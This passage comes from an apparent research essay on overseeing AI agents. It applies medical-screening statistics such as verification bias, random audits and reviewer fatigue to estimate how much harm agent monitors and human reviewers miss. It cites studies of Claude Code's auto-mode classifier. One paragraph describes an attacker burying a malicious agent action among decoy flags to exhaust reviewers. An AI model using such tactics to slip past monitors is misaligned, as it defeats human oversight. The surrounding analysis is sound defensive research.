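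The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second check was most needed. The 5% figure is based on just six cases, too few to measure the difference well.

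The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the decline.

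There are several reasons not to apply the 13.6% to a team that reviews flags. The testers were judging commands while trying to get coding done, on projects that weren't their own, and they had little to lose. A reviewer whose whole job is to judge flags would probably do better. Anthropic makes the classifier and published the study to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The commands were plainly dangerous, which suits the classifier, because it had missed more of the less clear-cut actions in Anthropic's earlier test and in AmPermBench. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can tell whether the testers had a strict criterion or had stopped reading.

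In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. That could be correct, because a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97% of commands if fewer than 3% were objectionable. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work. Plans are easier to read than commands and come up less often, and people can dislike a plan without finding it dangerous. The contrast suggests that reviewers engage more when requests are rare and understandable, but it can't show how many dangerous commands they approve.

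Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers of permission systems that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. Some users stop reviewing altogether, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. Some users who approve automatically still pay attention, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

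Reviewers' habits can also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The agents may have improved, which would justify approving more, but approval rose more with each reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date. The fall in comments also suggests less careful reading, although better code needs fewer comments.

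### The hours in a queue

At five minutes each, reviewing World A's 5,080 flags takes about 423 hours a week. That would keep between ten and eleven reviewers working full-time on flags, and it comes to almost six hours for each of the 72 harmful actions they catch. A team of two would have less than a minute per flag, which isn't enough to read a long trajectory.

Computer security teams already have queues like this. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, write that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of people in these teams experience burnout. Analysts' declining attention to so many alerts is usually called "alert fatigue". Srikumar and Nguyen add that judging a flagged agent often takes knowledge of the field it works in, such as banking compliance, which makes it harder to hire more reviewers. Doctors similarly override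 many of the drug-safety warnings from prescribing software. Some of those warnings don't apply to the patient, so a high override rate, like a high approval rate, can reflect either fatigue or good judgement.

### When more review catches less

The deferral rules described earlier limit how many cases a reviewer gets, but they usually treat the reviewer's error rate as fixed. Each extra flag takes five minutes to read, and if a longer queue lowers the reviewer's catch rate, the flag also makes the reviewer more likely to miss harm in other cases.

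Suppose World A's operator lowers the threshold and adds 1,000 flags, each with a 0.001 chance of being harmful. That is above the earlier cut-off of 0.00056, so by that test they are worth sending. On average, one of them is harmful, which brings the number of harmful actions in the queue to 81. At a 90% catch rate, the reviewers would find about 73 of them instead of 72. But if the longer queue lowers their catch rate to 88.9%, they find 72 again, and the operator has paid for 83 more hours of review without catching any more harmful actions. If the catch rate falls further, the reviewers catch fewer than they did before the flags were added.

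Turan (2026) simulates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 agent actions that the author labelled by hand. An automated guard allows some actions and escalates the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, to a minimum of 20%. When C is 25, 42% of the dangerous actions get through if the guard escalates 64% of all actions, and 57% get through if it escalates everything. As the escalation rate increases, safety rises while the reviewer can keep up, then falls once the reviewer misses more dangerous actions through tiredness than the extra escalations catch.

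This result comes from a simulation, and the downward half of the curve follows from an assumed rate of tiring that Turan did not measure in people. Two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, so the simulation's best escalation rates, 64% to 72%, aren't a guide for ordinary traffic. The labels are also open to dispute. Three simulated reviewers, all language models with different attitudes to risk, judged the same actions with an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

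The simulation also includes an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless decoys that look worth checking. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 decoys are enough to get the malicious action approved 40% of the time. If it escalates 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 decoys. These numbers depend on the same assumed fatigue, but anyone who can add flags to a queue can use up reviewers' time.

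### Improving the queue

**Feedback after every case** may make reviewers less accurate when harm is rare, because almost all of it confirms that they were right to dismiss a flag. Caruso and colleagues found in their analysis that feedback after each answer made the shift toward a stricter criterion larger. In experiments they review, exaggerated feedback about missed targets had the opposite effect, but an operator would have to mislead its own reviewers to use it.

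Practice with common targets has better support. Wolfe's group tried several remedies in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection improved only with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. False alarms also rose, which would fit with the bursts making people more willing to report a target. A later experiment with pictures of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, confirms that a block of cases with feedback can change people's standards in the next block. An operator could start each shift with a practice set of old flags, half of them harmful, and show reviewers the answers. This would take little effort, but all of these experiments used images, and reading logs may be different.

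**Planting harmful cases** in the real queue would keep harmful cases common all day. To raise the share of harmful flags in World A from 1.6% to 10%, the operator would need to plant about 476 cases a week, which would add 40 hours of review. Someone would also have to make the cases realistic. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in an experiment that inserting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Planting cases is easier to justify for measuring the catch rate, which takes far fewer.

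**Queue caps** limit how tired a reviewer can get. US federal rules allow a technician to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides by eye in 24 hours. If fatigue caused the drop from 17% to 5% in the tester study, that is some reason to cap decisions per session as well. But a cap doesn't reduce the number of flags. If World A's team reaches its limit after 4,000 flags, the other 1,080 need more reviewers, or they become misses that look like cleared cases. Putting the highest-scoring flags first at least means reviewers are fresh for the most likely harms.

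Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers between queues and checking those who approve many cases in a row. Rotation might interrupt a habit, but reviewers could lose the familiarity with ordinary agent behaviour that helps them spot the unusual. Checking for long runs of approvals would work badly in World A. A run of 100 flags there has about a 20% chance of containing no harmful action, so careful reviewers would often trigger the check.

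A second-stage filter can shorten the queue and raise the share of flags that are harmful. Suppose it discards 90% of World A's false flags and keeps 76 of the 80 true ones. The queue falls to 576 flags, or 48 hours of work, and 13% of them are harmful. Reviewers then need to uphold about 95% of the true flags they see, up from 90%, to catch the same 72 harmful actions. If they caught 70% in the long queue, as the Boston radiologists did, they caught 56 harmful actions and would need to uphold about 74% of the true flags in the shorter queue to match that.

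A shorter queue with a higher share of problematic actions doesn't guarantee better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the seven. For the other group, a model approved eight routine actions and left people to decide on the remaining ten, including all seven, of which they blocked 53.9%. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, and the unrequested actions were common even before filtering. People also seemed to want some of these actions. More than 80% of each group let the assistant phone the airport unasked to confirm a flight.

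Filtering also helps less as the queue gets shorter. The people at Anthropic who review about 50 transcripts a week would need only around four hours at five minutes per transcript, so a stricter filter would save them little time and could discard more true flags.

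## Estimating missed cases when only flagged cases are checked

World A's monitor catches 80% of harmful actions, but a real operator would have to estimate that figure from checked cases, most of which were flagged. Medical statisticians have a standard correction for this imbalance, but it requires some missed cases, and there are very few of those when harms are rare.

### Why sensitivity looks too high and specificity too low

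In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) imagine 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Most of those with abnormal scans then have a biopsy, as do a few with normal scans.

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 35 |

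Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers (91%) and cleared 35 of 60 healthy people (58%). But doctors biopsied 75% of the people with abnormal scans and only 10% of those with normal scans. The biopsy records therefore include a larger share of the cancers the scan caught than of those it missed, which makes sensitivity look too high. They also include a larger share of the false alarms than of the healthy people the scan cleared, which makes specificity look too low.

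The size of the error depends on the ratio of the two checking rates, here 7.5 to 1. The records contain ten caught cancers for every missed one, 7.5 times the true ratio of about 1.3. The number of correctly cleared people per false alarm is too low by the same factor. In a strict cascade nobody checks the unflagged cases, so the ratio of checking rates is infinite, which is why World A's monitor appeared to have 100% sensitivity and zero specificity.

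Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had this bias.

Counting every unchecked case as healthy is no better. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) shows that this makes the estimated sensitivity and specificity too high. If a test catches 86% of cancers and only a tenth of the missed ones are ever found, the test appears to catch 98%. An operator who did this in World B would record a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.5%. The specificity would be about right, because harm is rare, but the true sensitivity is 20%.

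### The Begg–Greenes correction

Suppose doctors decided whom to biopsy from the scan result alone. Then the cancer rate among biopsied patients with abnormal scans, 50 in 75, is a fair estimate for all patients with abnormal scans, and 5 in 40 is a fair estimate for all those with normal scans. The biopsy records are misleading only because they contain the two groups in different proportions than among all scanned patients.

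Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed the correction named after them, which applies the cancer rate found in each group to everyone in that group. Two-thirds of the 100 people with abnormal scans gives about 67 cancers, and 12.5% of the 400 with normal scans gives 50. By this estimate, the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57% instead of 91%. The same calculation raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

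For a monitor, let N₁ and N₀ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and let h₁ and h₀ be the rates of harm among the cases that someone checked in each group. Then

sensitivity = N₁h₁ / (N₁h₁ + N₀h₀)

specificity = N₀(1 − h₀) / [N₀(1 − h₀) + N₁(1 − h₁)].

The correction can make a large difference to estimates from real data. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) uses records of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 of them also had the invasive test that settles whether their arteries are narrowed. Among those 471, the scan's sensitivity was 97.5% and its specificity was 14%. Weighting each group by its true size lowers the sensitivity estimate to 82% and raises the specificity estimate to 59%.

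Suppose reviewers in World B check every flagged action and a random sample of 10,000 unflagged ones, and never make a mistake. They find 80 harmful actions among the flagged actions and 3 in the sample. Applying the sample's rate of 3 in 10,000 to all 994,922 unflagged actions gives about 298 misses, so the estimated sensitivity is 80/378, or 21%, compared with a true sensitivity of 20%.

Reviewers' mistakes don't change the estimate if they miss the same share of harmful actions in both groups. But harm is far rarer among unflagged actions, and reviewers tend to miss a larger share of it when it is rare. If they caught 90% of the harmful actions among the flags and 45% of those in the sample, they would typically estimate World B's sensitivity at about 33%.

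### What the correction assumes

The correction assumes that the decision to check a case depends only on recorded features, such as whether the monitor flagged it. If the decision also depends on recorded features other than the flag, the operator has to do the calculation separately for each kind of case and add up the results.

Suppose, as before, that World B's 300 unforeseen harmful actions all belong to one type, which makes up 100,000 of the weekly actions. Reviewers check 10,000 unflagged actions of that type and 10,000 from all other types combined, and find 30 harmful actions in the first sample and none in the second. Pooling the samples gives an estimate of about 1,490 misses and a sensitivity of 5%. Estimating the two groups separately gives 300 misses and a sensitivity of 21%.

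No such adjustment is possible when people choose which cases to check for reasons that nobody recorded. Suppose World A's operator checks ten unflagged actions because users complained about them, and five turn out to be harmful. The formula would treat half of all unflagged actions as harmful and put the monitor's sensitivity below 0.02%. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the assumption can't be tested with the data, because the necessary information is missing.

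The prostate study by Day and colleagues is an extreme case of this problem because only one of the 221 men with three negative tests had a biopsy. Depending on his result, the formula would give an estimate of either 0 or 220 cancers among the other 220 men. Day and colleagues relay the advice to biopsy a random share of the men who test negative.

In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) build this into a method for checking software that searches medical records for a disease. Reviewers read every record that the software flags and a random sample of the rest. Because the unflagged records they read are chosen at random, the assumption holds by design.

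### What flagged cases can show by themselves

If nobody checks unflagged cases, World A's operator knows of 80 harmful actions and has 994,920 others that may or may not be harmful, so the monitor's sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.008% to 100%. In the heart-scan data, 44 patients who tested negative were checked, but the sensitivity could still be anywhere from 14% to 99.6% if any number of the unchecked patients could have been sick.

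Independent evidence that limits the number of harmful actions would narrow the range of possible sensitivities. If the operator were sure that its agents take at most 1,000 harmful actions a week, the monitor's sensitivity would have to be at least 8%. Arifin and Yusof describe a statistical method for studies of medical tests that check no negative results, which starts from an estimate of how common the disease is. For a monitor, the equivalent would be an estimate of how common harmful actions are. That estimate would largely determine the result, because it is the main difference between Worlds A and B.

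Comparing two monitors' sensitivities is easier than estimating either one, because the operator doesn't need to know the total number of harmful actions. Suppose both monitors score the same actions and reviewers check everything that either one flags. Each monitor's sensitivity is its number of true flags divided by the total number of harmful actions. The total is the same for both, so it cancels when the operator divides one sensitivity by the other. If the first monitor catches 80 harmful actions and the second catches 60, the second is three-quarters as sensitive. Their sensitivities would be 80% and 60% if there were 100 harmful actions in total, or 20% and 15% if there were 400.

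In *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, Broemeling (2011) gives a hypothetical example of 82 patients who have both a CT and an MRI scan for lung cancer. Doctors check only the 61 patients with at least one positive scan. CT finds 26 cancers and MRI finds 23, so CT is 1.13 times as sensitive as MRI. CT also raises fewer false alarms (13 against 17), so it is the better test on these figures, although nobody knows how many cancers both scans missed.

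The same data also put an upper limit on each test's sensitivity. The two scans together find 35 cancers, so CT's sensitivity is at most 26/35, or 74%, and MRI's is at most 66%. An operator could use a second monitor in the same way to show that the first one misses at least a certain share of harmful actions. Any harmful actions that both monitors miss would make the sensitivity of each even lower.

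*Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* reports ratios of sensitivities from a study that checked only patients with at least one positive test. It also reports ordinary sensitivities, on the grounds that almost nobody who tests negative on all three tests has the disease. That assumption may be reasonable for three tests that detect different signs of a well-understood disease, but it would be risky for three monitors whose designers all had the same list of known attacks in mind. In World B, all three monitors could miss the same 300 harmful actions.

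### Prostate cancers below the cut-off

Doctors have long screened for prostate cancer by measuring PSA, a protein in the blood. They typically recommended a biopsy when the PSA level was above about 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they learned little about cancer in men with lower levels.

In 2003, a team led by Rinaa Punglia tried to correct for this using a screening study of 6,691 men. *Lowdown on PSA levels* (Karr, 2003) reports that 705 of the men had a biopsy because their PSA was above 2.6, a physical examination had raised suspicion, or both. The team used the biopsy results to model how the chance of cancer varied with PSA, age, race, family history and the examination, and applied the model to the men who had no biopsy. This extends the Begg–Greenes idea to several recorded features at once.

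For men under 60 and a cut-off of 4.1, the correction lowered estimated sensitivity from about 43% to 18% and the false positive rate from 22% to 2%, according to *PCA3 Testing for the Diagnosis and Management of Prostate Cancer* (Bradley, Palomaki and Gutman, 2013). By this estimate, the usual cut-off missed 82% of cancers in men under 60 and 65% in older men. But Punglia's team acknowledged that factors missing from the records might have influenced both who had a biopsy and who had cancer.

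The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial provided a more direct test because it recommended a biopsy after seven years to every man without a cancer diagnosis, whatever his PSA. In the placebo group, 2,950 men had a biopsy although their PSA had never been above 4.0 and their examinations had always been normal. Of these men, 449 (15.2%) had cancer. The rate was 6.6% among men with a PSA of 0.5 or less and 26.9% among those with a PSA between 3.1 and 4.0. Of the 449 cancers, 67 were high-grade.

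Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, calculated PSA's accuracy from 8,575 men in the same trial's placebo group, 65.2% of whom had at least one biopsy. At a cut-off of 4.1, sensitivity was 20.5% and specificity 93.8%. That sensitivity is much closer to Punglia's corrected 18% than to the uncorrected 43%. However, the trial admitted only men with a PSA of 3.0 or lower, which probably reduced the number of cancers above the cut-off and so lowered sensitivity.

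The two studies produced different estimates of how well PSA ranks men by risk. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen man with cancer has a higher PSA than a randomly chosen man without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Punglia's correction raised the AUC for men under 60 from 0.69 to 0.86, but the AUC in the trial was 0.68 overall and 0.70 for men under 70.

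The PSA test's estimated sensitivity is much higher if researchers count only the missed cancers that later cause symptoms. *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* reports a sensitivity of 86.3% on that basis at a cut-off of 4, or 55.4% after allowing for cancers that were still silent. Part of the remaining gap may arise because biopsies also find small tumours that might never have caused trouble. Operators of AI agents also have to choose which misses to count, and a check that counts every unauthorised edit will give a lower sensitivity than one that counts only serious damage.

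Low sensitivity alone doesn't justify a lower cut-off. Karr quotes the urologist Gerald Chodak, who opposed lowering the PSA cut-off because nobody yet knew whether routine PSA testing saved lives.

### When there are too few misses to count

In Cronin and Vickers's example of 500 people, biopsies of 40 people with normal scans found cancer in 5. Each of those 40 stands for ten people, so finding a few more or fewer cancers changes the corrected sensitivity a lot. It is 57% with 5 cancers, but would be 77% with 2, 87% with 1, and 100% with none.

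Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease, and set the test's true AUC at 0.750. They then hid most of the diagnoses, keeping more of them for people with high test results, and applied the correction. They did this five times with the same people. The number of misses available to the correction ranged from 0 to 4, and the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550, barely better than chance, to 0.852.

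They went on to repeat the whole simulation 2,000 times for each of several checking rates.

| People checked | Middle 95% of the corrected AUCs | 95% confidence intervals that contained the true AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 30% | 0.677 to 0.813 | 89% |
| 60% | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
| 60%, with almost nobody checked at low test results | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

The simulation satisfied the correction's assumption, and with 10% of people checked, the average estimate was 0.758, almost exactly right. But any one study could be far off, and its confidence interval often didn't reflect this. The last row shows that checking more people doesn't help unless the checks find more misses.

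Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published studies. In Punglia's data, one extra missed cancer among men under 60 with a PSA below 0.9 would lower the corrected sensitivity at that level from 100% to 80%, and the AUC from 0.86 to 0.78. A study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single miss would have reduced it to 70%. A heart-scan study with 32 misses reported a corrected sensitivity of 65%, which would change only to 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40.

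Monitoring agents resembles the fragile cases, because harmful actions are rare and a good monitor leaves few of them unflagged. In World A, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged actions contains 0.2 misses on average. No sample of this size can give an estimate near the true sensitivity of 80%. About 82% of samples contain no misses, and the operator would estimate a sensitivity of 100%. About 16% contain exactly one, and the operator would estimate about 99 misses among all unflagged actions and a sensitivity of 45%.

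The usual formulas can also hide the problem. If the sample contains no misses, Tang and colleagues' formula estimates zero variance for the sensitivity, as though the operator had measured it perfectly.

A larger sample would help in World B, but finding 32 misses there would take about 100,000 checks, or more than 8,000 hours of work at five minutes per check. World A has only 20 misses a week, so its operator would have to combine several weeks of data even if reviewers read every action.

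### Auto mode's 52 overeager actions

Anthropic reports that auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions, or about nine of 52. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 30% for the miss rate. This range doesn't include the uncertainty from how Anthropic found the 52 actions. All of them had been refused or flagged, so the test set couldn't include overeager actions that had gone unnoticed.

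A test set with too many conspicuous actions would make the measured miss rate too low if those actions are also easier for the classifier to catch. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of conspicuous overeager actions and 50% of inconspicuous ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Its overall miss rate is then 30%, but if conspicuous actions make up 82% of the test set, Anthropic would measure about 17%.

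The later study with 1,053 paid testers gives some idea of the size of this effect, because Anthropic planted the dangerous commands and so knew about all of them. The classifier missed 11% of the commands overall, but only six (4%) of the 143 that testers stopped. If Anthropic had built a test set from only the commands that people refused, it would have underestimated the miss rate by more than half.

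The error could also be in the other direction. Those commands were plainly dangerous, whereas most of the overeager actions the classifier missed depended on what the user had authorised. Employees know what they meant by a request, so they can refuse an action that looks fine to anyone reading the transcript. If the 52 contain an unusual number of these, the test is harder than ordinary use. The classifier may also be better than people at noticing a deletion buried in a long script, and such cases are probably scarce in the test set. Finding out which effect is larger requires checking actions that nobody refused or flagged.

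The fast filter will probably miss more than 6.6% of a new set of actions, because Anthropic tuned it on the same 52 actions used to measure that rate.

### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

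These figures are positive predictive values. If the grading is accurate, a flagged session was more likely to contain serious unrequested harm when a person had approved the actions. The figures don't measure how common such harm was in either mode, because that also depends on how many sessions the pipeline flagged and how much harm it missed.

Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline correctly flags 63 harmful ones in each. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions are harmful, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Detected harm would be the same in both modes, and auto mode would look better only because the pipeline raised more false flags on its sessions. This could happen if auto mode sessions are longer and give the pipeline more chances to raise a false alarm, or if the pipeline flags attempts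 that auto mode has already blocked.

The number of harmful sessions found per 100,000 would be a fairer comparison, but Anthropic doesn't report the totals needed to calculate it. It would also be misleading if the pipeline were less sensitive in one mode. Auto mode's classifier has already blocked the harmful actions it detects. If the pipeline tends to miss similar actions, it will miss a larger share of what remains, making auto mode look safer than it is.

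Users also choose their mode, and they may choose differently for risky work. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, describe a similar difficulty in a cervical screening trial that randomly assigned women to different sample collection methods. More women dropped out of the group whose samples a clinician collected, and those women may have been at higher risk, so the remaining groups weren't necessarily comparable. Claude Code users aren't randomly assigned to a mode in the first place. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to production systems, where an error is most likely to score 7 or more. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if manual approval stopped as much of it as auto mode would have. Grading a random sample of unflagged sessions from each mode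 would show how much harm the pipeline misses, but Anthropic would also have to compare similar tasks to separate the effect of the mode from the effect of the work.

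## Checking what was not flagged: samples, planted cases and late reports

An operator can't tell from flagged cases alone how many harmful actions the monitor misses. Evidence of misses comes from reading actions that the monitor didn't flag, planting harmful actions in the traffic, or learning of a miss from another source. These checks take very different amounts of work. A large random audit can take twice as long as reviewing every flag, while a complaint from an outsider takes the operator no work to obtain but may arrive months after the damage.

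### Random audits

An audit sample is a set of unflagged cases that the operator chooses by a known random procedure and sends for review. Each harmful case in the sample also stands for others that nobody read. To estimate the total number of misses, the operator adds up

1 / (the case's chance of selection)

over all the harmful cases in the sample. This is the inverse-probability estimator. In the earlier World B sample of 10,000, each unflagged action had about a 1 in 99.5 chance of selection, so the three harmful ones give 3 × 99.5, the same 298 misses as the Begg–Greenes correction. The estimator also works when the operator samples some cases more heavily than others.

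A sample of 10,000 unflagged actions contains 3.2 harmful ones on average in World B and 0.2 in World A, so most audits in World A find nothing. An empty audit still gives an upper bound on the rate of misses. If a share p of unflagged actions is harmful, a sample of n contains none with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An operator who finds nothing in n cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

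If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged actions and find no harm, the upper limit on the miss rate is 3 in 10,000, or about 298 misses a week. With 80 true flags, that puts the monitor's sensitivity above 21%, which just about rules out World B but doesn't come close to showing that the monitor catches 80%. To show that sensitivity is above 50%, reviewers would have to read about 37,000 unflagged actions without finding any harm, which would take 3,100 hours at five minutes each. Even in World A, a sample that large would contain a miss more often than not. The operator can spread the work over many weeks, but only if the miss rate stays roughly constant.

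These limits also hold only if reviewers recognise harm when they read it. If they recognise only 45% of it, an audit of 10,000 actions that finds no harm allows up to about 660 misses instead of 298. False alarms can distort the estimate even more. If reviewers wrongly call one harmless action in a thousand harmful, they will report about ten false finds in 10,000, and the operator will estimate almost 1,000 misses when there are only 20. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests*, a 1974 paper, describes a Manchester hospital's method of retesting a sample of women with negative smears after three months and scaling up the positives. It warns that the result is useful only if false positives are rare enough to ignore. An operator can have several people check each apparent find, because there will be few of them.

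### Sampling high scores more heavily

Most monitors give the harmful actions they miss higher scores than typical harmless ones. Suppose the top-scoring 5% of unflagged actions, about 50,000 a week, contain 80% of the misses. Harmful actions are then 16 times as common in that band as among all unflagged actions. Auditing about 600 actions from the band, which takes 50 hours, would find an average of 0.2 misses in World A and 3.1 in World B, nearly as many as auditing 10,000 drawn from all unflagged actions.

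But the 80% figure is likely to be wrong in World B. The monitor doesn't detect the 300 unforeseen harmful actions as harmful, so it may give them ordinary scores. If they are spread evenly across the unflagged actions, only 15 of them fall in the top band, along with 16 of the 20 other misses. A sample of 600 from that band then contains 0.4 misses on average, and about two-thirds of such samples contain none. The estimator can't correct for this, because actions below the band had no chance of being selected and so have no weight. Some audited actions therefore have to come from below the band.

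The best sampling rate for estimating the total number of misses is proportional to the square root of the rate of harm. In World A, with 80% of the misses in the top band, harm is 76 times as common there as below it, so the operator should sample that band at about nine times the rate used for lower scores. The lower scores are so numerous that they still receive about 70% of the audits. This plan needs about 4,000 audits to match the precision of 10,000 random ones. The reduction is useful but much smaller than the earlier drop to 600 audits suggested, because those 600 cover only cases near the threshold.

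Operators can also group the unflagged actions by something other than the monitor's score, such as the tool the agent used or whether its setup is new. If all of World B's unforeseen harm occurs in one type of action that makes up a tenth of the traffic, 1,000 audits of that type find three cases on average. Operators don't know in advance which type that is, but sampling each type separately at least ensures that reviewers see some actions of every type. A second monitor that works differently from the first could pick out further cases to sample more heavily.

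### Dividing a week's reviews

Audits leave less time for reviewing flags. Suppose World A's team can read 5,080 cases a week, exactly the number of flags, and makes room for audits by dropping the lowest-scoring flags. Suppose also that the lowest 500 flags contain 1 true one, the lowest 1,000 contain 4 and the lowest 2,000 contain 12. The team takes 70% of its audits from the low scores and 30% from the top band.

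Finding a harmful action when auditing low-scoring actions is strong evidence of a problem that the monitor doesn't recognise, because World A has only four misses in that range, while World B has 289 if its unforeseen harm is spread evenly. The table shows the chance that ten weeks of audits include at least one such action.

| Audits a week | True flags left unread a week | Chance of a low-score find, World A | Chance of a low-score find, World B | Extra audits pay if the chance of being in World B is above |
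|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.5% | 66% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3% | 88% | 6% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 6% | 99% | 32% |

The last column compares each row with the row above, using the earlier cost of 10,000 for a missed harm. Going from 500 to 1,000 audits leaves three more true flags unread each week. Reviewers would have upheld 2.7 of them, so the extra audits cost about 270,000 over ten weeks. They also raise the chance of discovering World B by 22 percentage points. If the operator could then improve the monitor until the cascade caught 72% of the unforeseen harm, it would stop 216 more harmful actions a week, worth 21.6 million over the next ten weeks. The expected gain in World B is therefore about 4.9 million, so the extra audits are worth adding if the chance that the operator is in World B is more than about 6%.

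An operator who put that chance at 10% would choose 1,000 audits a week. The numbers depend on my assumptions about the lowest-ranked flags and how quickly engineers can fix a monitor, but the pattern should be common. The first few hundred audits replace flags that are nearly all false, so reviewers miss few real problems by skipping those flags. Later audits replace flags that are more likely to be correct, and they add less information.

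A team as small as Anthropic's couldn't do this by hand. If its reviewers spent half of their roughly 50 weekly reviews on random unflagged transcripts and found nothing for a year, they could conclude only that fewer than about 0.23% of unflagged transcripts were harmful, by the rule of three. That limit is higher than the share of transcripts that the monitors flag. At this scale, models have to do most of the audit reading, and someone has to measure how much the models miss.

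### Rescreening cervical smears

Cervical screening laboratories have decades of experience with audits. A technician examines each smear under a microscope, and a pathologist normally sees only the ones that look abnormal. US federal rules require laboratories to have a qualified person re-examine at least 10% of the smears that technicians judged negative. The 10% must include some smears from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer, so the audit is partly stratified. Deciding who belongs in that group takes some judgement. The Wadsworth Center (2015), New York State's public health laboratory, responded to a commenter on its guidance who asked whether clinical information alone was enough to identify high-risk patients.

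The rule has measured sensitivity poorly. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports that most US laboratories that use rescreening claim sensitivities well above 95%, while large blinded studies put the true figure at around 80%. The main reason is that rescreening catches only 30% of missed smears when any abnormality counts, however slight, and 0% when the threshold is higher.

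Suppose 1,000 smears are abnormal and technicians catch 800, a sensitivity of 80%. Rescreening a tenth of the negatives covers about 20 of the 200 misses and finds 6. The laboratory scales this up to 60 misses and reports a sensitivity of 93%, or 99% if it forgets to scale up. Rescreening also does little to protect patients, since it has corrected only 3% of the misses.

British laboratories gave every negative smear a quick second look instead of fully rescreening 10% of them. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that experts recommended this because it was at least as good at preventing misses. Wales set the time at 60 seconds a slide. A quick look can be much less accurate than a careful one and still find more misses, because it covers ten times as many slides. If careful rescreening finds 30% of the misses it covers, a quick look at everything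 needs to find only 3% to do as well. But if a full reading takes five minutes, spending one minute on every slide takes twice as long as fully reading a tenth of them. *The status of cervical cytology in Swaziland, Southern Africa* reports that severe staff shortages sometimes made both methods impossible there.

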